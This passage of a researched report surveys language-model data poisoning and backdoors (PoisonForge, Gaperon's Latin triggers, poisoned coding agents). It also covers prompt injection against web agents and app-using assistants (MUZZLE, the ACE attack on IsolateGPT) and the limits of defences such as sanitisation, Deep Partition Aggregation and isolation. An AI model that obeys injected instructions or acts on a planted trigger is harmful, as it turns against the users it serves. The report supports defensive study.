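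In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), again including Oprea, used as few as 10 poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to insert a chosen year, animal, place or name into poems. Eleven of the 12 did so more than 70% of the time in their most vulnerable set-up.

That headline figure takes the best of 16 versions of the attack for each model. The average over all versions was 38.8%, and on two other writing tasks it was 22.0% and 12.3%. Model size made no consistent difference, but the design of the poison did:

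- Repetition: when each poisoned example mentioned a fixed word five times, the models used it in 57.7% of poems, compared with 26.0% for a single mention.
- Length: with a single mention, success fell from 33.7% for texts of 100 words to 11.4% for texts of 1,000 words.
- Type of word: the models could learn a general rule such as "mention a year". They saw only seven different years in the poisoned examples but went on to use 39 on average. They couldn't do the same with people's names.

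The method of fine-tuning mattered even more. Most of the tests used LoRA, which saves computing power by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. When Sun and colleagues trained all the model's numbers instead, average success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They think full training dilutes the poison. They also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times smaller for full training, which may explain part of the gap. Chaudhari and colleagues had also tested full training and reported that their attack did not depend on LoRA.

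Both experiments also favoured the attacker because the clean data contained no examples of the targeted task, so every poem or review summary the model saw during this training was poisoned. A real data set might include hundreds of clean summaries that counteract the poisoned ones. The models also went through the data ten times in the Gibble study and six times in PoisonForge. Oprea's "few dozen" is therefore realistic for a small fine-tuning set in which the attacker supplies all the examples of some task, but these two studies don't show that it holds more widely.

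### Poisoning outside the laboratory

NIST's 2024 release says that attackers are exploiting AI systems' exposure to untrustworthy data, but it cites no specific case. There is little public evidence that an outsider has secretly poisoned the training data of a widely used language model. Thomas Germain's false web page caused real products to give false answers, but it probably reached them through live search.

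Most of the recent reports describe demonstrations. In *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Priyadarshini (2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned a downloadable model in about an hour for less than $100. A criminal would also have to persuade people to use the altered model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned data sets and tampered models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The team works at Microsoft and includes Giorgio Severi, Oprea's former student and a lead author of Phantom. This harm is more serious than gibberish or advertising, but the research examines what attackers could do and does not report a known victim.

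TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting the data they learn from. This shows that some people want to poison models, but not that they have succeeded. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, poisoned their own pre-training data with three-word Latin triggers that make the model change language. They did this openly, to give researchers something to study.

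The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. In PoisonForge, the poisoned models' scores on standard tests differed from the originals' by an average of one percentage point, so a company relying on these tests would probably not have noticed the attack.

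## The view that defences are still immature

The claim that mitigations are hard to develop has the least support in Oprea's own words. In the abstract for her October 2024 keynote at AISec, she said she would discuss "the challenges of developing mitigations" and several open problems in securing AI systems, but she did not name a defence or explain why mitigations are hard to develop. Her reasons have to come from the NIST reports she co-wrote and her research papers.

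She was more specific at the Arlington panel, though she was talking there about using AI to detect cyberattacks. "There are many false positives," Cohen quotes her as saying. "That is the number one challenge." She also warned that AI used for defence "could become the weakest point in the system".

### False alarms and weak points

Even a low false positive rate can overwhelm the people who check alerts. Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, and 100 of them belong to an attack. A detector catches 99% of the attack events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than 100 people working full shifts.

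In general, if a share $p$ of events are attacks, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the attacks and a share $f$ of the harmless events, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

When attacks are rare, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on $f$, the rate at which the detector wrongly flags harmless events. If that rate were only 0.01%, about half of the alerts would be real. But a detector that raises fewer alarms usually misses more attacks.

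Cohen does not report why Oprea thinks AI could become the weakest point, but Vassilev and colleagues describe cases in the 2025 edition that fit her warning. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter, so that later malicious emails would get through. Others submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, and caused it to misclassify that family. Both systems kept learning from what people sent them. Some detectors for industrial equipment have the same weakness because operators retrain them as the plant changes. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor during retraining can cause the detector to miss a later attack.

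### What changed between the NIST editions

The overall judgement hardly changed between the two editions. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" for protecting models against hostile prompts, and in March 2025 that current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques".

The advice changed more between the two editions. Against indirect prompt injection, the 2024 edition lists ways to stop the model from following injected instructions: training it on human feedback, filtering instructions out of retrieved text, using a second model to detect attacks, and checking for unusual activity inside the model. Elsewhere it briefly recommends controlled gateways and other ordinary security measures. The 2025 edition keeps most of the model-level defences and adds that designers may want to assume that some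 attacks will succeed. They can use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted sources only through a tightly defined interface. For example, a model that reads incoming email might have no permission to send any.

The 2025 edition also warns that attackers can fool the second model, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. This is similar to Oprea's panel remark about network defence.

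Vassilev and colleagues find a serious limit in every major defence they review.

| Defence | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attack inputs with the correct answers | Takes more computation and usually lowers accuracy |
| Randomised smoothing | Adds random noise to an input and takes the likeliest answer | Guarantees the answer for only some inputs |
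| Formal verification | Proves that small changes to an input can't alter the answer | Costs too much for large models |
| Data sanitisation | Removes suspicious training examples | Often misses small amounts of well-hidden poison |
| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for the pattern that sets off a backdoor | Generally assumes a fixed pattern |
| Differential privacy | Limits how much one record can affect the result | Lowers accuracy and doesn't stop people copying the model |

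### Data nobody can inspect

Usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a foundation model. A published data set may be only a list of links to other people's servers, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what it serves. The publisher can supply a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each page so that developers can reject any page that has changed. But this doesn't help if the page was already malicious when the publisher listed it, and it also rejects pages whose owners have made legitimate edits. Vassilev and colleagues doubted in 2024 that hashing would scale to some of the largest data sets.

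Sanitisation works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, so it offers little protection if an attack needs only a small number of samples. One early method tests each example and leaves it out if adding it makes the model less accurate. This would be far too slow for billions of web pages. It could also miss a backdoor, which may not lower accuracy until someone uses the trigger.

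### Defences that break when attackers adapt

Many defences looked strong until somebody designed an attack against them. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who got past 10 methods for detecting evasion attacks. Florian Tramèr and others later defeated 13 more defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

Some of the failed defences relied on hiding the gradient from attackers, for example by adding a processing step that made it useless. Attackers responded by replacing that step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. The defences had made the usual attack harder to run, but the model was as easy to fool as before.

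Researchers who propose a defence should therefore try hard to break it themselves, but this takes time and they have little incentive to succeed. Vassilev and colleagues also complain that papers on defences use such different assumptions and tests that their results often cannot be compared.

Tramèr proved that detecting inputs designed to evade a model is about as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly.

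### Accuracy and the lack of guarantees

A defence can protect a model against attacks but reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs too much to be worth using. Suppose, for illustration, that one model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 20% of attacked ones, and another is right on 88% and 55%. The first would probably suit a photo-sorting app, and the second might suit a system that checks passports. Vassilev and colleagues expect organisations to make this choice case by case, and they note that making a model more robust can also make it less fair.

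The lack of guarantees is a deeper problem. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove that a system is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. The contrast somewhat overstates the certainty of cryptography, since most everyday encryption relies on an unproven assumption that certain problems are hard to compute, although cryptographers can state exactly what they are assuming.

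Some theoretical results limit what defences can achieve. According to one that Vassilev and colleagues cite, if a model has any chance of behaving in a forbidden way, some prompt will make it do so, though that prompt may be hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing models before release, because testing can prevent many attacks and make the rest more work than most attackers are willing to do.

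Differential privacy is the main exception, because it does come with a proof. Take two data sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one person's record. A training method $M$ satisfies the basic definition if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, so an attacker learns very little from the result about whether the record was there. But a small $\varepsilon$ requires a lot of noise, which makes the model less accurate, so organisations often choose a large one. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. Under the basic definition, that value guarantees almost no privacy, because one record could raise the probability of a result by a factor of about 330 million.

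The real leak may be far smaller than this worst case. Researchers can estimate it by planting canaries, fake records that are easy to recognise, and measuring how strongly they show up in the model's output. Oprea helped develop one such method, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, for models trained across many users' devices. Defences are most mature in privacy, but even there developers have to measure how much protection they are getting.

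### A poisoning defence that comes with a proof

Vassilev and colleagues cite a method, Deep Partition Aggregation, that partly addresses Oprea's warning about a few dozen poisoned samples. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each sample the attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model.

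Suppose the winning answer gets $n_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $n_2$. By adding $m$ samples, the attacker can move at most $m$ votes from one to the other, which narrows the gap by $2m$. The answer is therefore safe if

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

In an invented example, 250 models classify a road sign, with 190 voting "stop" and 60 voting "speed limit". The gap is 130, so even 64 poisoned samples could not change the result. If the vote were 130 to 120, five might be enough.

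The drawback is that each model learns from only 1/250 of the data. That may be acceptable for a simple classifier with plenty of examples, but a language model trained on so little would be much worse, and running 250 of them for every answer would take a lot of computing power. Voting also works better for choosing from a short list of answers than for producing open-ended text. Vassilev and colleagues list applying such methods to large language models as an unsolved problem.

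Developers can instead inspect a finished model for signs of a backdoor, but most tools for doing so were built for image classifiers. One requires training thousands of models for comparison. Giorgio Severi and others found that some methods for cleaning training data failed against backdoors in malware detectors. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues mention early proposals to look for backdoors in the model's internal workings or to detect triggers in incoming inputs. They also recommend treating the model as an untrusted part of the system, whatever the inspection finds.

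### Testing web agents

Oprea's recent work on AI agents, the subject announced for her April 2026 seminar, covers both attacks and defences.

In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), including Oprea, present a tool that automatically tests web agents against indirect prompt injection. In tests of two agent designs and three language models across four web applications, it found 44 attacks with 10 harmful goals. Three attacks crossed from one application to another, and one was a phishing scheme aimed at the agent instead of its user.

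An attacker needs only an ordinary user's ability to post a comment or send a message to carry out such an attack, but to find it they must first run a copy of the agent and watch what it sends to its language model. Syros and colleagues argue that ordinary browser protections don't help much, because designers built them around human judgement. An agent can do harm using only actions that the browser allows.

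The 44 attacks show that the tool can find working attacks with little human help, but they don't measure how often an agent would encounter such an attack or how often it would succeed. Syros and colleagues also ran everything in a simulated web, which makes the tests repeatable but leaves out any extra monitoring a real company might have.

### ACE: plan first, then look at the apps

Oprea's group has also tried to build a defence. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant that uses third-party apps, one or more of which may be malicious. They first attack IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app separately but still lets a central language model read the apps' descriptions and outputs.

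In their example, a user wants to compare taxi fares from two apps. A malicious app could use its description to get its rival left out of the plan. It could also return text that made the assistant report an inflated fare for the rival or stop before checking the rival. The isolation didn't help because the central model still read text written by the attacker.

ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, handles a request in three stages:

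1. **Abstract plan.** A language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for it. To summarise a file, the program might call a "document loader" and then a "text summariser". These are placeholders, and the model doesn't know which apps the user has installed.
2. **Concrete plan.** The system matches each placeholder to an installed app. It judges every app separately, so one app's description can't push out another. Where it can, it prefers apps that need fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network. It then checks where the data will go, and rejects a plan that would, for example, send financial data to an email app cleared only for personal data.
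3. **Execution.** Each app runs in its own container with limited permissions. A central program passes data between apps and checks that it has the right type. No language model in charge of the plan ever reads an app's output.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a standard set of 1,054 prompt injection cases. The attacker's apps never ran with any of the language models they used. ACE also stopped all three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT.

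This perfect score reflects ACE's design more than the models' ability to resist manipulation. The attacks depend on a model reading hostile text, and ACE keeps that text away from it, so a better-written injection wouldn't help the attacker. But the test only checks whether the system calls an unwanted app. A malicious app chosen for a legitimate job could still return a false fare.

ACE was much less impressive at completing tasks. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, it completed 75.2% of them. It chose the right app 82.1% of the time, and the app then ran correctly in 91.7% of those cases. When one model did both planning jobs, ACE completed between 47.2% and 67.8% of the tasks. The security measures did not cause all of these failures, since models also make mistakes without them, and newer models would probably do better.

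ACE also handles only single requests, not yet conversations. Users have to label their sensitive data, and the system won't detect leaks of anything they forget to label. Li and colleagues leave out attacks that break out of a container or infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

Oprea has also worked on the risks between agents. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) let users decide which other agents may contact theirs and for how long. They report very little slowdown and no loss in task performance. An agent needs a token to contact another, and according to *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), the token expires after a set time and allows only a limited number of requests.

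### Robust models or secure systems

Developers can make models harder to fool, or they can accept that attackers will fool them and limit the damage. Oprea's recent work favours limiting the damage. Li and colleagues write that language models "cannot be trusted to keep flows of private and public information separate", so ACE enforces the separation with fixed rules. SAGA likewise controls an agent's contacts from outside the model. Li and colleagues mention CaMeL, a system other researchers developed at about the same time, which also uses a restricted program to control what a model can do with data.

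The case for this approach is that it avoids the cycle of broken defences. If the software correctly enforces a rule that an email app may not receive bank details, the rule holds however an attack is worded. The approach also allows a narrower and more useful promise than "this model is safe".

The main objection to ACE is that it limits what an agent can do. ACE works when the system can write its plan before reading anything untrusted. The plan can include branches and loops, but the system can't add a new step in response to what it finds along the way. A web agent often has to read a page to decide where to click next, and the attacker hides the instruction in that same page. An agent that has to act on what it reads therefore still needs a model that is hard to fool, and Oprea's tests on web agents suggest that developers don't have one yet.
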